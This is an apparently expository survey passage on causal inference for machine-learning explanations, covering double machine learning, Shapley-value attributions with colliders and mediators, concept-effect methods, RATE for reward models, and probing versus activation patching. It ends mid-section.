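A model can also predict accurately when a confounder is missing. *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, an example in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, simulates wages. A college degree adds 2.0 to the hourly wage, and ability raises both wages and the chance of getting a degree. When the regression leaves out ability, the share of wage variation it explains falls only from 0.975 to 0.968. But the coefficient for the degree rises above its true value, because it now includes part of the effect of ability.

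### Measured confounding and double machine learning

Ad spending has no hidden confounder. In the simulation it depends on monthly usage and on how recently the product was upgraded, which both affect renewal and are both in the data. SHAP still suggests that ad spending has an effect, because XGBoost favours simple models and ad spending combines information about these two real causes in one column. A model that relies on that column can predict well, but it approximates the true average outcome poorly, and a causal reading of its output would need a good approximation.

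Since the confounders are recorded, the analyst can adjust for them. A flexible way to do this is double machine learning, set out in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016). For ad spending, it works as follows:

1. Split the customers at random into several groups and set one group aside.
2. On the remaining customers, train one model to predict ad spending from the possible confounders, and another to predict renewal from the same confounders.
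3. Apply both models to the group set aside and subtract the predictions from the actual values. The leftovers, called residuals, are the parts of ad spending and renewal that the confounders don't predict.
4. Repeat until every group has had its turn, then fit a line that predicts the renewal residuals from the ad-spending residuals. Its slope is the estimated effect.

If advertising worked, customers who got more of it than predicted from their usage and upgrade date should also renew more often than predicted. When both models in step 2 are linear and the analyst skips the splitting, the result equals the coefficient on ad spending from an ordinary regression that also includes the confounders. Double machine learning can use any prediction method in step 2, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that the confounders act linearly.

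*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) explains why both sets of residuals are necessary. If the analyst corrected only renewal for the confounders, any error in the renewal model that was correlated with ad spending would directly bias the estimate. When the analyst corrects both renewal and ad spending, the two models' errors affect the estimate only through their squares or their product, which are much smaller than the errors themselves when those errors are small. A common requirement is that each model's error shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases. The squared errors then shrink faster than n^(−1/2), the rate at which sampling noise shrinks.

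The splitting in steps 1 and 3 deals with overfitting. A model that has partly memorised a customer's data gives misleading residuals for that customer. In a simulation of a related estimator, where the true effect was zero, Ahrens and colleagues found that estimates using boosted trees without splitting were off by 0.37 on average, and their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. Splitting reduced the average error to 0.02, and the intervals then contained the true value 96% of the time. When they reanalysed data on how pay affects the time it takes to fill jobs on an online labour platform, different reasonable choices of prediction method also led to substantively different conclusions.

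For ad spending, Dillon and colleagues got a p-value of 0.85. This means that if advertising had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 85% of the time. The test therefore gives no evidence of an effect, which is correct because advertising has no effect in the simulator. But once usage and upgrade date are fixed, simulated ad spending varies only through a random multiplier between 0.90 and 0.99. With so little variation in real data, a high p-value could not rule out a modest effect.

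They then applied double machine learning to discounts, adjusting for all seven other features, and estimated a large negative effect. Monthly usage and bug reports partly reflect product need, so adjusting for them presumably removed some of the bias, but the rest remained in the discount residuals. The linear example has no other measured features to adjust for, so the residuals are just X and Y minus their averages, and double machine learning gives the same −1.0 as the simple line.

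The method improves the adjustment, but it can't reduce the bias from unmeasured confounders (*Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning*, 2024). *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the confounding bias, rather than a prediction, among the covariates. This can show which measured features matter most for the adjustment, but it can't assign a share to an unrecorded variable such as product need.

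### Effects that pass through another feature

The simulator assigns sales calls at random, so they have no confounder, yet SHAP still understates their effect. A call directly raises the renewal score by 0.005. It also counts as an interaction, which adds 0.015, and raises product need by 0.1, which adds 0.018. These effects total 0.038, excluding smaller effects through usage and discounts.

Interactions are a mediator here, because part of the effect of a call passes through them. The model can use either feature to make its predictions, so the attribution assigns much of the effect of calls to interactions. Adjusting for interactions, in double machine learning or any other method, also removes this part of the effect. The resulting estimate only shows whether an extra call would help if the total number of interactions stayed the same. A manager deciding whether to make more calls needs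 the total effect.

Dillon and colleagues recommend dropping the downstream feature. Dropping interactions alone would not be enough, because sales calls also raise product need, which affects discounts, usage and bug reports. To demonstrate the remedy, they fitted a model using only sales calls, and its SHAP values were much closer to the true effect. This worked only because the calls were random. Real sales staff choose whom to call, so a model with a single feature would suffer from confounding.

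### Collider bias and suppression

A feature can also get an attribution when it neither affects the outcome nor shares a cause with it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example with two features. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, with mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but both raise glucose. A common effect like this is known as a collider, since two arrows meet at it.

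Given both features, the probability of diabetes is

P(Y = 1 | G, C) = σ(0.4·(G − 0.4C − 109.3)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Take a glucose reading of 130. If the patient's breakfast had a carbohydrate value of 20, the probability of diabetes is 99%. If the value was 60, it is only 21%, because breakfast already explains most of the high reading.

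A good model should use breakfast in this way. Breakfast is a suppressor: it has no association with the outcome, but it helps the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. The trouble begins when someone looks at the attribution for breakfast. Its conditional Shapley value is

φ_C = ½ (E[Y | C] − E[Y]) + ½ (E[Y | C, G] − E[Y | G]).

The first bracket is zero because breakfast and diabetes are independent, and the second is negative after a large breakfast, so large breakfasts get negative attributions. A reader might conclude that eating more carbohydrate protects against diabetes. The marginal version would not help, because the model's output does fall when someone enters a larger breakfast and leaves the glucose reading unchanged.

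Martin and Haufe propose causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley, which are computed by setting the other features instead of observing them. The second bracket becomes E[Y | C, do(G)] − E[Y | do(G)]. A glucose level that someone has set gives no information about breakfast or diabetes, so the bracket is zero and breakfast gets no credit. Glucose keeps the credit it had, including the part that comes from knowing what the patient ate. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature's cc-Shapley value is zero if the causal graph has no open path between the feature and the outcome.

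They also ran three experiments. In the first, they generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features and a target, and measured how the coefficient of one feature changed when they added a second feature. When the second feature acted almost entirely as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its original value, while setting it left the coefficient unchanged. An algorithm recovered the causal graphs from the data, which was possible because the relations were linear, the noise was not Gaussian and there were no hidden confounders.

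The second experiment simulated patients whose body mass index raised their risk of diabetes. Body mass and diabetes both affected average blood sugar and current glucose. The conditional Shapley values made high body mass look protective, and the cc-Shapley values reversed this. The third experiment used real measurements of eight proteins to predict the level of one of them. The protein PKC had a slight positive association with the target when considered alone. Its conditional Shapley values were mixed or negative, but its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This is weaker evidence than the simulations provide, because the correct attributions for the proteins are unknown.

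The method requires a known causal graph and no hidden confounders, and in its current form it is too slow for large numbers of features. It also doesn't show what to change, because it sets the other features but only observes the one it is explaining. In this example, glucose gets a large value even though lowering a patient's glucose would not change whether the patient has diabetes. Martin and Haufe compare the method with do-Shapley values, which set every feature and give both breakfast and glucose zero. They consider this a drawback because glucose is clearly informative about diabetes, but zero is the right value for both features when choosing an intervention.

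### Is it safer to adjust for more features?

When an analyst can't tell whether a feature is a confounder or a mediator, Dillon and colleagues suggest that adjusting for it is generally safer. They reason that unnecessary adjustment tends to hide or split up real effects, while failing to adjust tends to produce false ones. This reasonably describes sales calls and ad spending, but unnecessary adjustment can also produce false effects.

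Suppose X has no effect on Y. One hidden variable, U₁, influences X and a measured feature Z, while another, U₂, influences Z and Y:

X = U₁ + noise, Z = U₁ + U₂ + noise, Y = U₂ + noise.

If all the hidden variables and noise terms are independent with variance 1, X and Y are uncorrelated, and a regression of Y on X correctly gives a coefficient of zero. Adding Z to the regression changes the coefficient to −0.2. Z is a collider, so adjusting for it connects X to Y through the two hidden variables. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) calls this M-bias, after the shape of the graph.

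They also discuss a well-known puzzle from epidemiology, in which babies of mothers who smoke are more likely to die than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses. A plausible explanation is that smoking is only one cause of low birth weight. A small baby whose mother doesn't smoke must be small for some other reason, such as a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking. Adjusting for birth weight would then make smoking look protective for these babies.

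Double machine learning can give biased estimates when the candidate features include colliders or mediators. In *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021) tested a version that automatically selects features that predict either the outcome or the feature of interest, then adjusts for all of them. They simulated 1,000 cases with 100 candidate features and a true effect of 1. The estimate was too low by 0.12 on average when ten of the candidates were M-bias colliders, and by 0.53 when the ten were mediators that shared a hidden cause with the outcome. With only one such feature among the 100, the estimate was too low by 0.05 for a collider and 0.13 for a mediator. The method tends to select these features because they are good predictors.

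Hünermund and colleagues then re-estimated the gender wage gap in six waves of an American household survey from 1981 to 2011. The original study had left out marital status because women's decisions about work probably influence it. When Hünermund and colleagues made marital status available, the algorithm selected it in every wave, and the estimated gap was 10.6% larger on average than in the original regressions. This shows that the estimate is sensitive to one questionable feature, but the true gap is unknown, so we can't tell which estimate is right.

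Adjustment can also magnify an existing bias. In the linear discount example, suppose the discount also depends on W, a recorded variable with variance 2, such as a randomly timed promotion, that is unrelated to product need and affects renewal only through the discount. Now X = −U + W + h, so Var(X) = 4, and the slope without adjustment is 0.5 − 3/4 = −0.25. Adjusting for W removes the variation in discounts that came from the promotion and leaves a variance of 2, half of which comes from the hidden confounder. The slope becomes 0.5 − 3/2 = −1.0, so the bias doubles from −0.75 to −1.5. W is an instrument, a kind of variable more useful for other methods than for adjustment.

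*On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) warns that whenever some confounding remains, predicting the feature of interest more accurately makes the bias worse. This is a concern for double machine learning, which begins by predicting that feature as well as it can. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (2017) extends the result to many nonlinear models but also constructs exceptions. Adjusting for a confounder, and not only for an instrument, can also increase bias. In a simulation in *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020), adjusting for a confounder made the bias about 65% larger, because the confounder was only weakly related to the outcome and another confounder remained hidden.

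Sometimes the estimate is biased whether a variable is included or left out. If Z in the M-bias example also had its own effect on Y, it would be both a confounder and a collider, and either choice would bias the estimate. Cinelli and colleagues show that which bias is larger depends on how strong the hidden links are, so even an analyst with the correct graph could not choose without further assumptions.

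## What changes when explanations use concepts or properties of text?

Many explanations use concepts, such as a striped wing or a polite tone, instead of the model's actual inputs. Hidden confounding then becomes a problem again, even if anyone can run the model as often as they like, as the example of snow in a picture showed. Nobody can set a concept alone, because no single input holds its value. Testing whether stripes matter requires a second image in which the wing is plain, and any other difference between the two images may also change the output.

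The causal graph has arrows from the concepts to the image and from the image to the output. The last arrow is the model itself, which we can query, but the arrows into the image represent a process in the world that we can't query. Adjusting for all the other inputs works when the feature is itself an input. It fails here because the pixels mediate the concept's effect on the output, so holding them fixed would remove that effect. Adjusting for the other concepts could work, but someone has to list and label them, and may omit one that matters.

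### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave an early definition of what such an explanation should measure. For a concept C that is present (1) or absent (0), an image I and a classifier f, the causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

In their structural causal model, setting C changes that concept and no others. This assumes that a concept can change on its own, which fails when two concepts exclude each other, as day and night do.

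Their example is a set of street photographs in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose a classifier recognises bicycles without relying on cars. Editing out the cars would barely change its output, so the causal concept effect of cars is close to zero. But a method based on correlation would report that cars help to explain why the classifier detects a bicycle.

Goyal and colleagues had TCAV (2018) in mind, which looks for a direction in the network's internal activity that separates images with the concept from images without it. It then calculates the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the class's score. If cars and bicycles usually appear together, the direction for cars may partly represent bicycles.

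They tested this on images of a single bar, where the class is the bar's orientation and the concept is its colour, red or green. Because they drew the bars themselves, they could recolour each one and measure the true effect. They trained classifiers on data in which colour and orientation were correlated to different degrees.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Estimate from generated images | Conditional difference | TCAV score |
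|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The conditional difference compares the average output for red and green bars without recolouring anything. This comparison misleads when colour and orientation are correlated, as in the top row. If the two orientations are equally common, 60% of red bars are horizontal, against 40% of green ones, so a perfect classifier that ignores colour would still give red bars an average "horizontal" score 0.2 higher than green bars. The TCAV score is a share of images, not an effect size, so it is not directly comparable with the other columns, but a reader who saw 0.76 would be unlikely to guess that colour had no effect.

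Concepts are harder to change in natural photographs, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model, which learns to produce images with a given class and concept. They generated pairs of images from the same random numbers, changing only the concept within each pair, and averaged the difference in the classifier's output between the two images. The table shows the resulting estimates. A variant that starts from a real image and generates its counterpart did worse, estimating an effect of 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39.

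The generator learns from the same confounded images as the classifier, so it may add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. The estimated effect of the class label itself should be large, and the estimated effect of a meaningless random concept should be close to zero. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are wrong, though they can be wrong even when both checks pass. On photographs of celebrities, where the true effect was unknown, the generator gave an estimate of 0.057 for the effect of blonde hair on a gender classifier's output in a mildly biased dataset. A second generator gave 0.049, and the conditional difference was 0.152. Two generators can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the results on the bars. All the tests with exact answers used concepts that a programmer could set directly, so their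 effects could be measured without a generator.

### Correcting the concept labels

A hidden cause can also distort the labels that people give to concepts. This matters for concept bottleneck models, which predict a list of concepts from an image and then predict the class from those concepts alone, so that the predicted concepts serve as the explanation. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, studied such models on 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, in which people had marked 312 concepts such as "green back". Green light in a photograph changes the pixels and may also lead the annotator to mark the bird's back as green. A network trained on these labels can then learn to predict a green back from green light.

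Bahadori and Heckerman assumed a causal graph for this, though other methods for image concepts try to learn the graph from data. Here y is the species, u is the hidden confounder, d is the part of the concepts that u doesn't distort, c is the annotator's label and x is the image:

d = f₁(y) + noise

c = d + h(u)

x = f₂(u, d) + f₃(y) + noise

The term f₃(y) allows for an incomplete list of concepts, since the species can affect the image in ways that the list doesn't cover. The key assumption is that u is independent of y. If so, averaging the labels over all photographs of a species gives

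E[c | y] = f₁(y) + a constant,

because the average of h(u) is the same for every species. The method therefore trains the network to predict the species average of each concept instead of the label for the individual photograph. Afterwards, a second network predicts the species from these predicted concepts.

They describe the species as an instrument, like the randomly timed promotion in the discount example, because it affects the concepts and is independent of the hidden confounder. An instrument normally has to affect the outcome only through the feature, but in their graph the species also affects the image directly. The method relies mainly on the independence, which is doubtful for birds. Photographs of cormorants usually contain water, so the background depends on the species, and averaging over the species would not remove the background's influence.

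In one photograph of a pelagic cormorant, the annotator marked both the back and the upper tail as definitely green, a value of 1. The averages for the species were 0.12 and 0.07, and the corrected network predicted 0.11 and 0.16. These predictions look like an improvement, but the same averaging would erase a real difference, such as an unusually coloured bird.

The overall results have a similar weakness. With the correction, the average correlation between concepts predicted from the image and those predicted from the species rose from 0.406 to 0.508, and the share of photographs with the correct species among the top five guesses rose from 39.5% to 49.3%. But the corrected targets are computed from the species, so training on them should bring the predictions closer to the species whether or not it removes confounding. Simulations with known concepts are better evidence. In them, the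 ordinary method's bias did not disappear as the sample grew, and the corrected concepts were closer to the true ones. However, these simulations made u independent of y by design.

Another potential fault of a bottleneck is that the network's representation of one concept may carry information about another. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) tests for this by comparing cases in which one concept keeps its label while another changes. If the representation of the unchanged concept still affects the output, it carries more than that concept's own effect.

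### When a concept is missing from the list

Suppose a language model scores restaurant reviews as F + S, where F is how positive the review is about the food and S is how positive it is about the service. The effect of F on the score is 1. Reviews that praise the food tend to praise the service too, with S = 0.5F + R, where R is uncorrelated with F. The score is therefore 1.5F + R. Nobody has labelled S, so the regression includes only F and gives it a coefficient of 1.5. This is the omitted-variable bias from the previous section, with the model's score in place of renewal.

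In *MCCE*, Gao and Chen (2024) propose a way to make up for missing concepts. They take the language model's internal representation of each review and subtract everything the observed concepts can predict linearly. The remainder provides several "pseudo-concepts", which are uncorrelated with the observed concepts by construction. A linear model then predicts the score from the observed concepts and the pseudo-concepts.

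In the example, R would be a perfect pseudo-concept. Adding R to the regression makes the fit exact, but F's coefficient stays at 1.5, because adding a variable uncorrelated with F doesn't change F's coefficient in a least-squares regression. The pseudo-concepts therefore can't remove the bias that Gao and Chen identify.

They can still reduce the error in the way Gao and Chen measure it. To estimate the effect of raising F by 1 in a particular review, they subtract the model's actual score from the predicted score after the change. With F alone, this gives

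1.5(F + 1) − (1.5F + R) = 1.5 − R.

With the pseudo-concept, R cancels and the answer is 1.5. The true effect is 1, so the error shrinks from 0.5 − R to 0.5. This improvement comes from a better fit to each review, and the confounding remains.

Gao and Chen tested the method on CEBaB, which began with 2,299 restaurant reviews. Human editors expanded it to 15,089 texts by changing what a review implied about the food, service, noise or ambiance. Running a model on both versions of a review gives a measured effect to compare with the estimates. Gao and Chen explained three language models, hiding one or two of the four concepts at a time. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and measured effects, so lower is better.

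| Model explained | Concepts hidden | Observed concepts only | Trained on edited pairs | MCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| BERT | 2 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| RoBERTa | 1 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

MCCE clearly improves on the regression that uses only the observed concepts. It roughly ties with a method that learns from human-edited pairs, and is more practical because it doesn't need such pairs for training. But even the best errors are large. With two concepts hidden, comparing a review with another that has the desired labels gives an error of 1.52 for BERT, and MCCE's error is only about a third lower.

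CEBaB was the only dataset with human-checked edits available to Gao and Chen, and human edits only approximate changing one concept. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces these edits with texts generated from explicit structural causal models. Changing a concept in these models also changes the concepts it causes, and a language model then writes the new text. The resulting effect includes these indirect changes, whereas the definition by Goyal and colleagues holds the other concepts fixed. Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods across five models and found substantial room for improvement. They also found that proprietary language models were much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of post-training.

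With real data, someone has to know the causal model, whereas a benchmark can supply it because the benchmark's makers wrote it. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) builds explanations on an explicit causal model of the concepts, but leaves unknown factors as hidden variables that nobody can usefully intervene on.

Similar measurements can test whether a language model's explanations of its own answers are faithful. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) does this by estimating how a model's answers change when a concept in the question is changed. To get more from limited data, it assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction.

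### The rest of the text as a confounder

An attribute of a text can also affect people. For example, factual errors in a machine-written article might change what readers believe. Articles with errors may also use more inflammatory language, so comparing them with accurate articles mixes the two effects. Assigning readers to articles at random would make the groups of readers comparable, but it would not separate these effects, because the articles with errors could still be more inflammatory.

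Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, therefore distinguish two effects. Write A for the attribute, R for the rest of the text, and Y(a, r) for a reader's response to a text with A = a and R = r. The natural effect compares texts with and without the attribute as they occur, so R differs between the two groups. The isolated effect is

τ = E[Y(1, R) − Y(0, R)],

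where R has the same distribution in both terms. The rest of the text is a confounder for this effect, since it is associated with the attribute and also influences the reader.

Almost every text is unique, so an analyst can't compare texts that are identical except for one attribute. R is in the text, so the analyst could in principle adjust for it, but in practice needs a shorter representation r. This could be counts of words in certain categories or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Whatever r leaves out becomes an omitted variable, even though a human could read it in the text.

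Lin and colleagues fit two models. One, written g, predicts the response from A and r, and the other predicts the probability of A from r. Their estimate is

average of [g(1, r) − g(0, r)] + average of [w · (Y − g(A, r))].

The weight w is 1/P(A = 1 | r) for a text with the attribute and −1/P(A = 0 | r) for one without it. The second average corrects errors in g, and the estimate is unbiased if either model is right. But neither model can account for information missing from r.

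To limit the remaining error, they adapt a general bound on omitted-variable bias:

|bias| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D.

Here σ² is the average squared error in predicting Y from A and r, which they call fidelity. ν² is the average squared weight, which they call overlap. Lower is better for both, and the analyst can estimate both from data. C_Y and C_D describe how much the omitted information would add to the model of the response and to the weights, respectively. The analyst has to assume values for them.

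A richer representation usually improves fidelity but worsens overlap. If r is detailed enough to reveal the attribute, some texts with the attribute will have P(A = 1 | r) close to zero. At a probability of 1%, a text gets a weight of 100. In the extreme case, r determines A, so there are no texts with the same r but different A to compare, as in model B, where X always equalled U.

Lin and colleagues combine the two measures in a robustness value, |τ̂|/(σν), where τ̂ is the estimated effect. The bias could bring the estimate to zero only if C_Y · C_D were at least this large. For example, an estimate of 0.10 with σ = 0.5 and ν = 2 has a robustness value of 0.10. If poor overlap raised ν to 5, the robustness value would fall to 0.04.

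They first tested this on Amazon product reviews, with five samples of 1,000 reviews each. They generated the number of "helpful" votes from ten word categories, so they knew the true effect of each category. They treated one category as the attribute and gave the method two to nine of the others. The estimates generally came closer to the true effect as more categories were added, although the first few made little difference. When the votes depended nonlinearly on the categories, adding more did not always improve the estimates. For internet slang, the robustness value dropped sharply after six categories, about when the estimate began to move away from the true effect.

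The second test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the person had lost more than 5% of their starting weight, and Lin and colleagues treated a clinical trial's result as the true effect. They tried many representations of the posts, and every 95% confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero. Two large embeddings gave estimates outside the trial's confidence interval, but compressing the embeddings to 200 numbers improved overlap and brought the estimates inside that interval.

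One of the most robust representations consisted of each post's scores on a set of word categories, assigned with help from a language model. To judge how robust the resulting estimate was to omitted information, the researchers removed relevant categories such as exercise, then hid the drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss" in the posts. If the unknown omissions were as strong as these known ones, bias up to the estimated bound would not have changed the sign of the estimate. The confidence interval still included zero, so the estimate may be robust to omitted information but too imprecise to show which drug works better.

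This test also assumes that all the confounding is in the text, and the bound doesn't cover violations of that assumption. The assumption holds when researchers assign texts to readers at random, but these Reddit users chose their drugs, and their reasons may not appear in their posts. The trial is an imperfect standard too, because its patients had type 2 diabetes and the Reddit users came from weight-loss communities.

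### Rewriting an answer twice

An analyst can also try to set the attribute directly by asking a language model to rewrite the text. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) does this to explain reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give higher-scoring ones. If the reward model scores long answers above good ones, the language model may learn to ramble.

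Comparing the average reward of long and short answers is a confounded test of whether length affects reward, because long answers may also be more helpful or better formatted. A more careful test is to have a language model rewrite each answer, with instructions to change only its length, and compare the rewards before and after. But language models tend to make other changes as well, such as fixing typos.

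RATE rewrites the answer a second time to restore the original attribute, then compares the rewards of the two rewrites without using the original answer's reward. Because both versions have been rewritten, side effects of rewriting that are equally likely in each should cancel on average.

Reber and colleagues demonstrate this with film reviews. They added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. Starting with a vowel should have no effect on the reward. One such review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o, the rewriting model, made it start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again, had no typos and also got −5.6.

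| Comparison | Estimated effect of starting with a vowel |
|---|---|
| Original with first rewrite | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 |
| Second rewrite with first rewrite | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 |

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite is unbiased under two assumptions. One is that the side effects of rewriting have the same distribution in both directions. The rewriting model doesn't have to make the same mistake every time, but it can't be more likely to fix typos when it makes a text positive than when it makes it negative. The other assumption is that the reward is a sum of two parts,

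reward = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(V),

where W is the attribute, Z is everything that rewriting leaves alone, and V is everything that it might change. The expected difference between the rewrites is then

[R₁(1, Z) + E R₂(V)] − [R₁(0, Z) + E R₂(V)] = R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z),

which is the effect of W. If typos cost more in a positive review than in a negative one, the reward does not split up in this way and the proof no longer applies.

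Some of the rewrites that Reber and colleagues print suggest that the first assumption can fail. When asked to make an answer negative, the model changed a list of what a degree in criminal justice enables graduates to do into a list of what it does not enable them to do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the second rewrite made the answer positive again. RATE would count that change of 0.07 as an effect of sentiment, but the negative version had also reversed the answer's meaning. This reversal did not cancel out because it appeared only in the negative version. Reber and colleagues advise reading samples of the rewrites and refining the instructions, and they accept that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

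RATE worked well in controlled tests. As typos became more common in reviews that started with a vowel, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. Another test measured how length affects a sentiment classifier, an effect that should be close to zero. As the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, the naive estimate changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and RATE's hardly moved.

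The true effects are unknown for real reward models, but the estimates depend on the method. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also tested a reward model designed to correct several biases in another reward model, including the length bias. By their estimates, it reduced the length bias less than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

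*BiasReducer* (2026), which edits reward models to reduce such biases, handles rewriting errors differently. It learns a coordinate for each of seven attributes, plus an extra one for changes that different kinds of rewrite have in common, and leaves the extra coordinate out of the edits. This doesn't require the errors to cancel, but it can only separate out errors that are shared across rewrites.

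### Omitted variables when the data change

Information that a representation has lost can also distort estimates of how well a language model will perform on new data. Suppose an analyst has labelled texts from one source and unlabelled texts from another. A standard method gives more weight to the labelled texts that resemble the unlabelled ones, then measures the model's performance on the weighted set. This works if the representation captures every relevant difference between the sources. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) points out that the representation can miss differences that lie outside the text, such as what the writer intended, as well as some that are in the text.

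They extend the earlier bound to this case by adding a penalty to the estimated loss, the measure of how badly the model performs:

worst-case loss = estimated loss + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

Now σ measures how well the representation predicts the model's loss, and ν measures how much the two sources overlap. C_Y and C_D again describe the strength of the omitted variables, and ρ measures how strongly their influence on the loss correlates with their influence on the weights.

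Lin and colleagues applied this to GPT-4.1, using competition mathematics problems as the original data and altered versions as the new data. One set changed only surface details, such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic of the problem. The standard method overestimated performance on both sets, and by more when the logic had changed. Because they had labels for the new problems, they could raise the assumed strength of the omitted variables until the worst case matched the true performance. They needed a much greater strength for the problems with changed logic. Most of the simpler text representations they tried showed almost no difference between these problems and the originals.

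The strength inferred this way also includes other errors. One word-category representation gave a negative estimate of ν², which is an average of squares and cannot be negative. This suggests that the weights had failed. The same representation also gave a very wide range for the strength of the omitted variables.

They also trained models to minimise the worst-case loss directly. In one dataset, people rated how positive a sentence sounded, and the two sources differed in how positive the writer had meant it to be. Performance improved most over the standard method when the assumed value of ρ · C_Y · C_D was about 0.8. For detecting hate speech, with training data from Reddit and new data from the social network Gab, the best value was only about 0.06. In both cases, performance declined when the assumed value was higher, and therefore more cautious.

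Without labels for the new data, an analyst can't find the best value this way. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing a plausible value by measuring how much a richer representation of the text adds. This can show what information in the text the simpler representation left out, but it may miss a writer's intention that isn't expressed in the text.

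## Does access to a network's internals remove the problem?

Concepts are hard to use in explanations because nobody can set one directly, but access to a neural network's internals seems to offer a way around this. As a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers with a copy of the network can record every activation and overwrite any of them during a run. If certain activations represent a concept, overwriting them might amount to setting the concept.

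Overwriting an activation is an intervention in the sense of do(X = x), so hidden common causes can't bias the measured effect, just as they can't when someone sets a model's inputs freely.

### Reading activations is observational

Another common method, probing, changes nothing in the network. Researchers collect activations from many inputs, label each input for some property, and train a simple classifier (the probe) to predict the label from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses that information.

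Suppose a network that scores reviews has two hidden units. Unit h₁ is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Unit h₂ is +1 for a long review and −1 for a short one, plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.6. The output is h₁, so h₂ has no effect on it. Half the reviews are positive, half are long, and 90% are either long and positive or short and negative.

The best linear probe for length is 0.4h₁ + 0.5h₂, and its sign correctly classifies 96% of reviews as long or short. Length also predicts the output, which is positive for 90% of long reviews and 10% of short ones, but only because length and tone are correlated in the data. Overwriting h₂ with any value leaves the output unchanged.

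The probe gives some weight to h₁ because tone helps to predict length. If researchers add the probe's weights to the activations, raising h₁ by 0.4 and h₂ by 0.5, the output rises by 0.4. The intervention does cause this rise, but entirely through tone, and researchers might mislabel it as an effect of length.

Trained networks also contain information that they don't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines networks trained on nested brackets. Probes could recover the nesting depth, the bracket that must close next (the top of the stack), and a measure of distance within the nesting. Removing the directions for depth and distance hardly affected performance, but blocking the connection to the top bracket made performance collapse.

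*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for a probe that detects true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

### How a patch can create the effect it measures

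Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations on one input with its activations on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save one component's activations from that run, then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activations substituted in. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the replacement changes the output for this pair of prompts.

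Researchers often want to find something smaller than a whole component, so they patch a single direction, a weighted combination of activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains this direction until patching along it produces the desired output. Makelov and colleagues show that the resulting direction may work through a path that the network doesn't normally use.

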